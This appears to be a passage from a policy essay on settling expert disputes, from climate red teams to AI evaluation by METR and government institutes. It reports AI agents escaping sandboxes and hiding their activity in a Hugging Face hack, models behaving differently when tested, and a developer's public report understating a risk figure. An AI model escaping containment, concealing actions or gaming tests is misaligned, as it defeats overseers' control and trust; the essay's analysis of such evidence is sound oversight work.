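Steven Koonin, a physicist who had served in President Obama's Energy Department, proposed a better-designed exercise in the *Wall Street Journal* in April 2017. A red team would critique a major climate report, a blue team would rebut the critique, and the two would keep exchanging documents until they had little new to say. A commission would moderate, then hold public hearings on where the teams agreed, where they disagreed, and what research might resolve the disagreements.

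Scott Pruitt, the head of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), took up the idea and suggested televising the debate. Many climate scientists objected that the reports already went through several rounds of review and that two equal teams would create false balance. John Kelly, the White House chief of staff, stopped the plan at the end of the year, so nobody knows how it would have worked.

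### The Energy Department's five authors

In 2025 Chris Wright, the energy secretary, commissioned a critique without a blue team. He chose five authors known for doubting mainstream assessments of the danger from climate change: Koonin, Judith Curry, John Christy, Ross McKitrick and Roy Spencer. Curry and Christy had been among the Republicans' witnesses at the 2017 House hearing. Wright chose the five shortly after the White House had dismissed more than 400 scientists working on the next National Climate Assessment, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *Trump DOE's Climate Skepticism Effort Violated Federal Law, Judge Rules*. A court later forced the release of records showing that the group had met in secret at least 18 times, according to TribLive's *Trump administration's climate skepticism effort violated federal law, judge rules*.

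The department published the report in July 2025, when the EPA proposed to repeal its "endangerment finding", the 2009 conclusion that greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare. That finding was the legal basis for limiting emissions from vehicles. The proposal cited the five authors 22 times, according to Environmental Defense Fund's *Court Rules Trump Administration’s Secret “Climate Working Group” Violated Federal Law*. The fund was one of two groups that sued over how Wright set up the panel.

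Andrew Dessler, of Texas A&M University, organised a rebuttal by 85 climate scientists, who called the report "not scientifically credible". Some researchers complained that it misused their work. Kristie Ebi, an epidemiologist, told Inside Climate News (*Trump Administration Dropped Controversial Climate Report From Its Decision to Rescind EPA*) that the report correctly cited her finding that some crops grow faster with more carbon dioxide. It left out her finding that doubling carbon dioxide reduced the protein in wheat and rice by about 10% and the B vitamins by about 30%. An outside reviewer with the right to a written answer would probably have caught the omission before publication.

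The National Academies of Sciences, Engineering and Medicine, which advise the government independently, also wrote a 135-page report. They found that the evidence linking emissions to harm had grown stronger since 2009. Guillén and Chemnick (2026), in *5 highlights in EPA's big climate rollback*, judged the report the most powerful critique the EPA received.

The lawsuit concerned the Federal Advisory Committee Act, whose rules on balance and openness also bind the President's science advisers. The Energy Department disbanded the panel soon after the suit began and argued that this made the case moot. Axios's *Battles aren't ending over DOE's contrarian climate science* (2025) quotes a department spokesperson as saying it wanted "a more science-based and less ideological conversation". In court the department argued that the panel's five members had merely exchanged information with an official.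 Judge William Young rejected that argument in September 2025, finding that the report gave policy advice and did more than review the literature, but he refused to order the immediate release of the panel's records (Climate Litigation Database, *Environmental Defense Fund, Inc. v. Wright*).

The government later stopped contesting the violation, according to E&E News' *Judge orders DOE to release records on climate working group*, and in December the judge ordered it to hand over the records. In his final judgment on 30 January 2026, he ruled that the panel had broken the rules on open meetings, records and balance, the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program reports. The public comment period on the EPA's proposal had closed four months earlier.

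Two weeks later the EPA repealed the endangerment finding anyway. In a footnote to the final rule, the agency said it was not relying on the five authors' report "for any aspect of this final action", because of concerns commenters had raised. It now argued mainly that the Clean Air Act did not let it regulate emissions in response to global climate change, so it had no need to resolve the scientific controversies.

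Kranz, Jenks and Dewey (2026), in *Eliminating the Foundation*, point out that the repeal still depends on a scientific finding that emissions from new American vehicles are too small to matter. Opponents say the EPA supported this finding with a new analysis that the public never had a chance to criticise. Menton (2026), in *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation*, quotes their July 2026 court motion, though he sides with the agency and calls the complaint "beyond trivial". The case was still before the court that August.

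The critics therefore discredited the report without changing the decision.

### What one-sided selection does

If an official appoints five critics because they are critics, their report will be critical whether or not the science is sound, so its existence is no evidence against the science. Its individual objections may still be good, but finding out requires someone to answer them before officials act. CIA analysts at least met Team B face to face in November 1976, whereas the climate scientists had to organise their own reply after the EPA had already used the report.

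Koonin's 2017 plan would have prevented much of this, because it gave the other side a team and had a commission moderate between them. An official could also let a body such as the National Academies choose the critics, or appoint a second team that suspects the opposite error. For AI, one team would look for reasons why a government's estimate of capabilities is too high, and the other for reasons why it is too low.

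People who think the President's science council is too unbalanced to study AI risks can sue under the same law, but the judgment in the climate case did not come until six months after the report was published.

### The science court

Rival teams can rebut each other indefinitely if nobody decides who is right. Arthur Kantrowitz, a physicist, proposed in 1967 that scientists act as judges. A presidential task force he chaired worked out the procedure in 1976.

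A government agency would choose a dispute and appoint an advocate for each side. The advocates would list the factual statements on which their cases depended, and each would accept or challenge the other's. Accepted statements would go straight into the record. A mediator would try to reword the challenged statements so that both advocates could accept them. The advocates would then cross-examine each other on any statements still in dispute, before judges who were scientists from neighbouring fields with no stake in the outcome. The judges would publish their factual findings but make no policy recommendations.

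The idea attracted wide interest, but no government ever held a full science court. The closest attempt was in Minnesota in 1977, when Governor Rudy Perpich proposed one on the health effects of a high-voltage power line that farmers were fighting. The plan collapsed. The farmers also wanted to argue about whether anyone needed the line and why it had to cross their land, which a court confined to scientific facts could not consider. Kantrowitz later ran a smaller version at Dartmouth College on missile defence, in which opposing experts agreed on some technical statements.

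That is too little evidence to say whether the judges would have been accurate. The procedure also suits some AI disputes better than others. Advocates for Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun could quickly agree that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and judges could examine whether the agents deliberately hid their activity. But the judges could not establish as fact that AI will automate AI research by 2028. A legislative committee could still borrow the easiest step by sending each witness the others' factual claims before a hearing and asking which ones the witness accepts.

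### Opposing experts in Australian courts

Australian courts have much more experience of hearing opposing experts together, which lawyers call "concurrent evidence" or "hot-tubbing". The practice began with economists in competition cases, and the Land and Environment Court of New South Wales made it routine in the 2000s.

Each side's expert first writes a report. The experts then meet, usually without the lawyers, and write a joint statement of what they agree on, what they dispute and why. At trial they take the oath together, and the judge goes through the disputed points one at a time. Each expert explains their position, comments on the other's and can question the other directly. The lawyers also ask questions. The experts' first duty is to the court, whoever pays them.

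Australia's Administrative Appeals Tribunal evaluated the practice in 2005. The tribunal's members were satisfied with it in most cases and found the evidence easier to compare. A small pilot in Manchester, which the legal scholar Hazel Genn reviewed in 2012, also drew favourable reports from judges and saved some time. Both studies relied mainly on participants' opinions. Gary Edmond, an Australian law professor, has objected that nobody has shown that the practice reduces bias or makes judgments more accurate. A confident expert may also dominate a hesitant one who is right.

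Even so, it fixes an obvious fault in the congressional hearings. If the Senate subcommittee had used it in July 2023, Dario Amodei and a sceptic would have had to write down together exactly where they disagreed about biological weapons.

### An adversarial collaboration on AI risk

The organisers of an adversarial collaboration ask opponents to agree on what evidence would change their minds, whereas a judge has to reach a verdict. The Forecasting Research Institute tried this in April and May 2023 as a follow-up to its Persuasion Tournament. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes what happened.

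The organisers recruited 11 "sceptics", nine superforecasters and two experts, who had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% and explained their reasons well. The other 11 participants were "concerned" AI safety researchers and generalists, whom the organisers expected to give a figure above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project, recommended many of the concerned group. The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity would not recover for at least a million years.

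The median sceptic worked on the project for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31. They argued on an online forum, and every two weeks each participant had a call with someone from the other camp to summarise each other's views and look for cruxes that would resolve by 2030. Moderators led about 35 of the calls. The sceptics also read essays arguing that AI is dangerous and questioned specialists who shared that concern, so the organisers put more effort into informing the sceptics than into informing the concerned group.

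After eight weeks, the median sceptic had moved from 0.1% to 0.12% and the median concerned participant from 25% to 20%. Even these shifts overstate how far the two groups persuaded each other. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them attributed the change to politicians and the public taking AI more seriously after the release of GPT-4. Five sceptics raised their estimates and four lowered them, and the sceptics' average fell from 0.54% to 0.46%.

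In a survey at the end, each camp described the other's best arguments much as the other camp did, but remained unpersuaded. The sceptics said that killing everyone is very hard and that many things would have to go wrong. The concerned group said that nobody knows how to make advanced AI reliably pursue human goals, and that competition discourages caution. Misunderstanding therefore does not explain the result, at least not in any simple way.

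### Why 2030 will not settle the argument

The participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes and turned the best into forecasting questions. Each person estimated how likely each event was by 2030 and how dangerous AI would seem if it happened. The table gives the median estimates for some of these questions, listing the chance of an existential catastrophe if the event happens and then the chance if it does not.

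| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance of event | Concerned: catastrophe if yes / no | Sceptics: chance of event | Sceptics: catastrophe if yes / no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testers find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 25% / 22.8% | 1% | 1% / 0.1% |
| The median superforecaster gives at least a 5% chance of extinction from AI | 30% | 28% / 16.7% | 5% | 1% / 0.02% |
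| Three of five named AI safety researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 20% | 6% / 32.4% | 3% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
| Major powers are formally at war for at least a year | 11.5% | 40% / 18.9% | 2% | 0.2% / 0.12% |
| AI solves novel mathematics problems | 10% | 20% / 23.8% | 20% | 0.12% / 0.1% |
| The US government requires tests before AI systems are deployed | 80% | 21% / 21% | 10% | 0.1% / 0.1% |

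The question about copying, resources and shutdown, which named the group now called METR, was the best at reducing disagreement. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate its effect with a typical pair, a sceptic at 0.2% and a concerned participant at 22.9%, who were 22.7 percentage points apart. If testers found these abilities, the gap would grow to 30.3 points, because the concerned participant would become more worried still. If they did not, it would shrink to 19.2. Pooling the two people's odds gave a 22.17% chance that testers would find them, so the expected gap is

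0.2217 × 30.3 + 0.7783 × 19.2 = 21.7 points

That is one point less than before. On the researchers' own logarithmic measure, the reduction is about 5%. Most of the expected agreement would come from seven quiet years that reassured the worried participant.

Part of the reason is that a sceptic who puts the probability at 0.1% cannot consistently expect more than a 10% chance of later raising it to 1%, since a 10% chance of 1% already accounts for the whole 0.1%. Any event that would alarm such a sceptic must therefore be one they consider unlikely.

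The camps also expected the danger at different times. Both gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. But the concerned group's median date for AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Events by 2030 cannot show which date is right. Sceptics expected a long tail of tasks that still needed people, slow progress in robotics, and decisions not to deploy some systems. For a wider set of disasters over the next thousand years, including a halving of the population or a severe fall in well-being, the concerned group's median probability was 40% and the sceptics' was 30%.

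The two camps reached these forecasts by reasoning differently. Sceptics reasoned that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted long theoretical arguments. Concerned participants pointed to the many large animals that died out after humans arrived. For each camp, the most informative question was whether people like themselves would change their minds. If leading AI safety researchers became much less worried, the concerned group would too, but the median sceptic would not change their forecast at all.

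The two camps could also interpret the same event differently. A worried person who heard that an AI had resisted being shut down might imagine it defying a government, while a sceptic might imagine a technicality. The organisers also concede that they may have missed better cruxes. They did not ask how people would respond if several surprising events happened together, as has arguably been the case since 2023.

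### How a legislator can use a list of cruxes

The results suggest which evidence is worth gathering. Tests of whether AI can escape control would raise sceptics' estimates of the risk tenfold if positive and somewhat reassure the concerned group if negative. Progress in mathematics would do little to change either group's views, and the solution of the Navier–Stokes problem in 2026 has not ended the argument. Near-term economic growth was uninformative for the median person in either camp, so a committee concerned mainly about catastrophe gains little from spending its hearing on growth forecasts.

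A legislator could misread the row on compulsory testing as showing that testing laws don't work. Participants were estimating how dangerous the world would look if such a law existed, and governments might pass one because AI had become more dangerous. The law's protective effect and the increased danger that prompted it could cancel out in their estimates.

A list of cruxes also shows where opponents could accept a conditional law. Suppose a bill would impose controls costing $1 billion a year, but only after accredited testers found that a model could copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown. Based on the medians in the table, a sceptic would see a 1% chance that the controls take effect by the end of 2030, and a concerned participant a 25% chance. They can both vote for the bill without first settling their disagreement, the sceptic because it will probably cost nothing and the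 concerned participant because the controls will take effect if the danger appears.

Some sceptics might not even ask for the condition. One said that policy should be the same whether the chance of most people dying is 1% or 25%, because both "easily cross the threshold of being 'too damn high'".

These numbers come from 22 people who, in the spring of 2023, spent only about ten minutes on most of the questions. Nine of the 11 sceptics were generalists, so the list may not describe what divides Hinton from LeCun. A committee could commission a new list from senior AI researchers, with a neutral body choosing both camps. The concerned side would have good reason to reject the trigger in this example, because waiting to regulate until a model can evade shutdown may be too dangerous. The two camps would have to negotiate an earlier warning sign, such as a model that can do two of the three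 things under supervision.

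## Testing the systems instead of weighing the witnesses

In the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration, the question that most reduced disagreement was whether an AI system can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown. Testers could answer that question, so a legislator who pays for such a test does not have to decide which researcher to believe. But somebody still has to design a test that measures what the researchers disagree about, get access to the system and interpret the result.

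### From a dispute to a test

Yann LeCun claims that, outside mathematics and software, current AI only replays knowledge people have accumulated. To test this, someone must first restate it as a claim that could be proved false. One version is that no AI system on sale can predict the results of unpublished chemistry experiments as well as working chemists can. Laboratories could describe a hundred experiments whose results they have not released, and the systems and the chemists could predict the outcomes. An organisation with no stake in the answer would run the test and keep the questions secret so developers could not train their models on them.

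Before anyone saw the scores, LeCun and an opponent would write down which result would change their minds, and legislators would decide how to respond to each outcome. Otherwise, LeCun could dismiss a high score by saying that chemistry is not the kind of understanding he had in mind, and his opponent could dismiss a low one by saying that next year's model will do better.

Officials can usually learn more when a system passes a test than when it fails. A system that completes a task under fair conditions can do it, but one that fails may lack the ability or may have been given poor tools or too little time. Some models can also detect that they are in a test and behave differently.

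### A sound benchmark and an unsound claim

People can draw the wrong conclusion even from a good test. *Validating Claims About AI* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025), a Stanford guide for policymakers, recommends asking what someone is claiming, what they tested, and whether the two match. It separates things a test can measure directly, such as accuracy at arithmetic, from abstract ones, such as intelligence. A high score in arithmetic is good evidence that a model can serve as a calculator, but a high score on Mathematical Olympiad problems is much weaker evidence that it is intelligent.

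Their main example is GPQA, a respected benchmark of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. The questions are so hard that experts with PhDs answer only 65% correctly. Some developers have cited high scores as evidence of graduate-level scientific reasoning. Salaudeen and colleagues compare three claims that someone might base on the same score:

| Claim about the model | Does a high GPQA score support it? | What further evidence it needs |
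|---|---|---|
| It can answer graduate-level multiple-choice questions in the three sciences | Mostly | Guidance on how to interpret the score |
| It can answer graduate-level questions in specialised sciences generally | Only partly | Other fields, such as medicine, and open-ended questions |
| It can reason generally at graduate level | Largely not | Other kinds of reasoning, tasks outside science, and comparison with established tests |

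They judge each claim by five kinds of validity. A test has content validity if it covers all the relevant cases, criterion validity if its results agree with an accepted measure, and construct validity if it measures the intended ability rather than, for example, skill at taking tests. It has external validity if its results hold in other settings. Consequential validity concerns the effects of using the scores, such as whether it disadvantages some groups.

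The EU's AI Act already uses benchmark performance in classifying models by risk, so a mistaken inference from benchmark results could put a model under the wrong rules. Salaudeen and colleagues want developers to state which claims their tests support, and why, before anyone uses a system in a critical field such as healthcare.

A claim may be true even if a benchmark doesn't support it, so an official who reads "unsupported" as "false" will underestimate some systems. In September 2025, the guide warned against inferring expert mathematical reasoning from results on Olympiad problems. That was sound advice about the evidence, but a year later AI agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which experts had failed to solve for decades.

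### Government testers

Britain set up what is now the AI Security Institute in 2023, and the United States followed with a body in the Commerce Department, which it later renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Both test frontier models for dangerous abilities, such as helping people hack computers or make biological weapons. The British institute also examines whether models could escape human control and how easily users can get around their safeguards. In late 2024 the two jointly tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release.

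Neither institute started with a legal right to examine a model. Companies gave them access by agreement and could withdraw it. In February 2025, *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) described Britain's approach to AI regulation as non-statutory. American practice has become stricter without a new statute. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) says that a law requiring approval before a model's release would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach.

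The British institute's results informed the dispute over Mythos, the Anthropic model that alarmed bank supervisors in April 2026. The institute asked the model to take over a simulated company network in a 32-step attack that the institute estimated would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos completed the attack in three of ten attempts, the first model to do so. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next-best model.

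The same results can make progress look sudden or gradual. With Mythos, the share of attempts that completed the whole attack rose from zero to three in ten, while the number of steps completed rose by only about a third. Ten attempts is also a very small sample. If each attempt had the same chance of success, that chance could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

The simulated network had no defenders watching it, and setting off alarms carried no penalty for the model. The institute therefore said it could not tell whether Mythos would succeed against a well-defended target. The test gave the supervisors good evidence that the model could carry out a long attack, but it did not settle practitioners' doubts about whether such an attack would work against real banks.

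A government tester such as CAISI may not be neutral. In September 2025, CAISI found that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek lagged behind the best American ones, most of all in software engineering and hacking. The finding is relevant to whether China would overtake American companies if they slowed down, and the commerce secretary presented it as a victory for American AI. The tests may well have been accurate, but CAISI reports to the commerce secretary's department, which promotes American technology.

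### METR's assessment of Anthropic

In 2026 Anthropic invited METR, a non-profit testing organisation, to study a claim central to the argument about recursive self-improvement. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR asked whether the company's AI capabilities were growing faster than before, and how much of any acceleration was due to AI.

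Over 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October, METR staff examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR accepts no payment for such work, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models. Chan and Huamani quote METR's description of its access to internal data as "unprecedented", but Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR could not freely use Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

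METR measured the progress of Anthropic's models mainly with an index that combines scores on many benchmarks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the index grew 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

Other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other developers. Bot Mutiny reports that METR offered two possible explanations for the drop. The scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are.

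METR was confident that growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI's help accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up, though it thought other causes had mattered more in late 2025. If the effects simply add up, an increase of 0.9 over the old rate would divide as follows:

Due to AI: 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72

Due to everything else: 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18

Without AI's help, Anthropic would then have been improving its models at about 1.2 times the old rate. But the 80% is much less certain than the 1.9, because nobody could observe the same company working without AI.

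METR's estimate covers "well-specified tasks", which a computer program or another AI model can grade. Improvement may have been slower on messier work, such as deciding which research is worth doing. Using the estimate to support a claim about AI research as a whole creates what the Stanford guide calls a problem of content validity. LeCun could accept the estimate without changing his mind, since he already makes an exception for mathematics and software. METR also understood that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help. But staff at Anthropic described signs that this could change soon, and METR found no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

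### What Anthropic removed

Outsiders cannot check much of this. Anthropic could redact any non-public information and, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that this information "could accelerate other AI developers".

That is a respectable reason, especially for anyone who fears a race, but it leaves the public relying on METR's judgement. METR had kept the right to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also acknowledged that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, so a sceptic with the same access might have chosen a different one.

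### The risk reports and the threshold

METR had earlier reviewed Anthropic's claims about automated research in the company's February 2026 risk report, for which Anthropic had surveyed employees about their use of its model. METR (2026) agreed that there was very little risk of the model causing a catastrophe by automating research, but found the report's evidence inadequate. The survey was small, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had seen only that evidence, but its own tests suggested that the model could not automate research. Officials benefit from a reviewer who judges the evidence and the conclusion separately, because a true conclusion can rest on bad arguments that later fail.

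In its August report, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less confident private version. Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two, and it thought the true figure was more likely to be lower than higher, but it also considered an overall factor above two plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

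METR concluded that the public report understated the acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it still agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but it thought Anthropic might already have crossed its own early-warning threshold by then.

The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters because of how Anthropic defined that threshold. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the company's safety policy has two conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. AI, rather than more computing power, must also be a plausible cause of the acceleration.

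METR's figure of 1.9 does not establish whether Anthropic met the first condition, because METR used a different baseline and measured only well-specified tasks. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thought the evidence showed that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. In a securities filing in early November, Anthropic wrote only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, it announced that it had met the threshold, citing its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not what it had observed from current ones.

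The policy allowed that reasoning, and acting on an expected danger is better than waiting for it. But the reasoning also let Anthropic declare the threshold met without conceding that the company had crossed it in the summer. An outside group had tested the claim, but Anthropic wrote the threshold, controlled the evidence and made the decision. Anthropic was also about to sell shares, though it is hard to tell which answer would have served it better, because rapid progress attracts both investors and regulators.

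### One incident, two readings

After the July 2026 hack of Hugging Face, researchers could examine an event instead of a forecast. Two METR staff members and a contractor for Redwood Research, a group that studies how to keep AI systems under control, wrote METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The developers had meant to isolate the agents from one another, according to InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026), so the agents' shared message board was itself a failure of containment.

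LeCun considers the incident "totally preventable". He argues, as Constantin reported, that the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" and that the sandboxes failed. By contrast, Don't Worry About the Vase's *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026) calls the agents' behaviour "exactly what has been predicted" by people who fear losing control of AI.

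If OpenAI rewarded agents for high scores and built an insecure sandbox, LeCun would expect some of them to escape. So would someone who thinks training can give AI systems goals of their own. The incident therefore does little to decide between the two explanations, though it is strong evidence against the view that current systems couldn't carry out such a hack.

The two explanations can also both be true. Bad sandboxes explain how the agents got out, but not why they then hid what they were doing. LeCun's account explains that only if hiding helped the agents get the scores OpenAI had asked for.

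A test could help separate the two. Investigators could build a sandbox with a deliberate gap that led only to a simulated network, tell the agents plainly to stay inside, and count how many left and hid it. If nearly all of them stayed, better instructions and better sandboxes would seem adequate for current systems. If many left, the problem would lie partly in the agents. Neither result would show how more capable systems will behave in 2030, which is what Geoffrey Hinton and LeCun mostly disagree about.

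### Rules that produce evidence

METR saw Anthropic's data and OpenAI's records because the companies agreed to share them. Casper and colleagues argue that governments should instead require companies to produce such evidence. They distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with AI systems, from process regulation, which governs how they do it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring nutrition labels is process regulation. Limited understanding of AI can be a good reason to postpone substantive regulation, but it is a reason to introduce process regulation sooner, because process rules can produce the missing evidence.

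Casper and colleagues list 15 objectives for process rules. Governments would set up testing institutes and register frontier models. Developers would have to report on their risk assessments, security, computing power and shutdown procedures, and obtain an independent assessment. The rules would also cover whistleblowers and incident reports. When they compared governments in February 2025, the EU fully met nine of the objectives. Britain and the United States each met only one, by having a testing institute, although American states have since passed laws on several of the others.

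Under one of the objectives, companies would publish redacted documents and give regulators the full versions. This would have helped with the Anthropic assessment, because officials could have checked what METR saw without revealing it to competitors.

Casper and colleagues also warn that existing evidence is a biased sample, because companies choose what to disclose and some harms are hard to measure. Past performance can also mislead, as when the space shuttle Challenger flew successfully nine times before breaking apart on its tenth launch. Companies may avoid recording dangers unless the law requires it, since lawyers commonly advise them that an engineer's email about a possible defect could later help someone suing the company.

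Developers may object that the paperwork is a burden and that the information will lead to stricter laws. The first objection is fairly weak for the largest companies, which have already promised to do much of this voluntarily. The second is probably right, but Casper and colleagues reply that disclosures serve their purpose if they persuade legislators to restrict AI.

Their opponents want more proof before governments go further. In a 2024 article, 17 researchers, including Rishi Bommasani and Fei-Fei Li, argued that policies involving a large commitment should address risks that meet a high standard of evidence. Casper and colleagues called the article's milestones "unworkably vague" and complained that it had not disclosed five authors' industry ties. The two sides are closer than this dispute suggests. The 17 researchers also favoured registration and incident reporting, and Bommasani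 later helped write the California report that recommended mandatory disclosure.

Waiting for evidence is a policy choice, because companies keep developing AI while officials wait. S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, came to regard the demand for scientific proof as "always a formula for inaction and delay". The same objection applies to process rules if a government adopts nothing further, since a company could file every document on time and still release a dangerous model. Rules that produce evidence therefore need an agreed consequence, such as a halt to release after a specified test result, if they are to help prevent harm as well as record it.

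### Three federal bills

Members of Congress proposed such consequences in late 2026, as part of the response to the evidence dilemma. Hashim and colleagues compare three measures: a draft of the SAFE AI Act from two House Democrats and one Republican, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stricter state laws.

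| | SAFE | MONITOR | FRONTIER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | Government evaluators working inside the companies | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations |
| Who decides | The commerce secretary can block a release | The government must approve each advanced model before release | The government can block dangerous models |
| Standard | Binding government safety standards | Conditions for a licence | No binding federal safety standards |
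| Probable result if evaluators disagree | The commerce secretary chooses | The licensing authority chooses | The government chooses, with no binding standard to guide it |

The last row is an inference from who would hold final authority, since Hashim and colleagues mention no procedure for conflicting evaluations. Such conflicts are likely. The SAFE draft would let CAISI require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow. METR's methods put Anthropic's growth in one year at between 1.1 and 2.9 times an earlier rate, so if the limit were twice that rate, Anthropic would have complied under some methods and broken the law under others.

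Congress could reduce this problem by having the regulator choose the method before anyone collects the data. It could also require evaluators who disagree to publish both results with their reasons, as dissenting members of the Bank of England's rate-setting committee do. A third rule could set which result stands until someone resolves the conflict. That choice would determine whether companies bear the delay from acting on the more worrying result or the public bears the risk of relying on the more reassuring one.

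Government and independent testers both have weaknesses. Government evaluators under the SAFE draft would answer to a department with an interest in American industry, and a politician would make the final decision. Independent organisations are further from politics, but if developers can choose among them, the most lenient will get the most work.

Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE draft the strongest of the three, but they see its timetable as its biggest problem. The commerce secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take effect only after 18 months. Even if the draft became law in March 2027, those measures would not start until September 2028, close to the date by which Daniel Kokotajlo thinks there is an even chance that AI will have automated AI research.

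The White House has moved faster, and its Super Intelligence Force has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. The developers will presumably pay these auditors, whereas METR takes no fee. If an assessment began on the deadline and took as long as METR's, it would finish in mid-March, a month after the task force is due to report.
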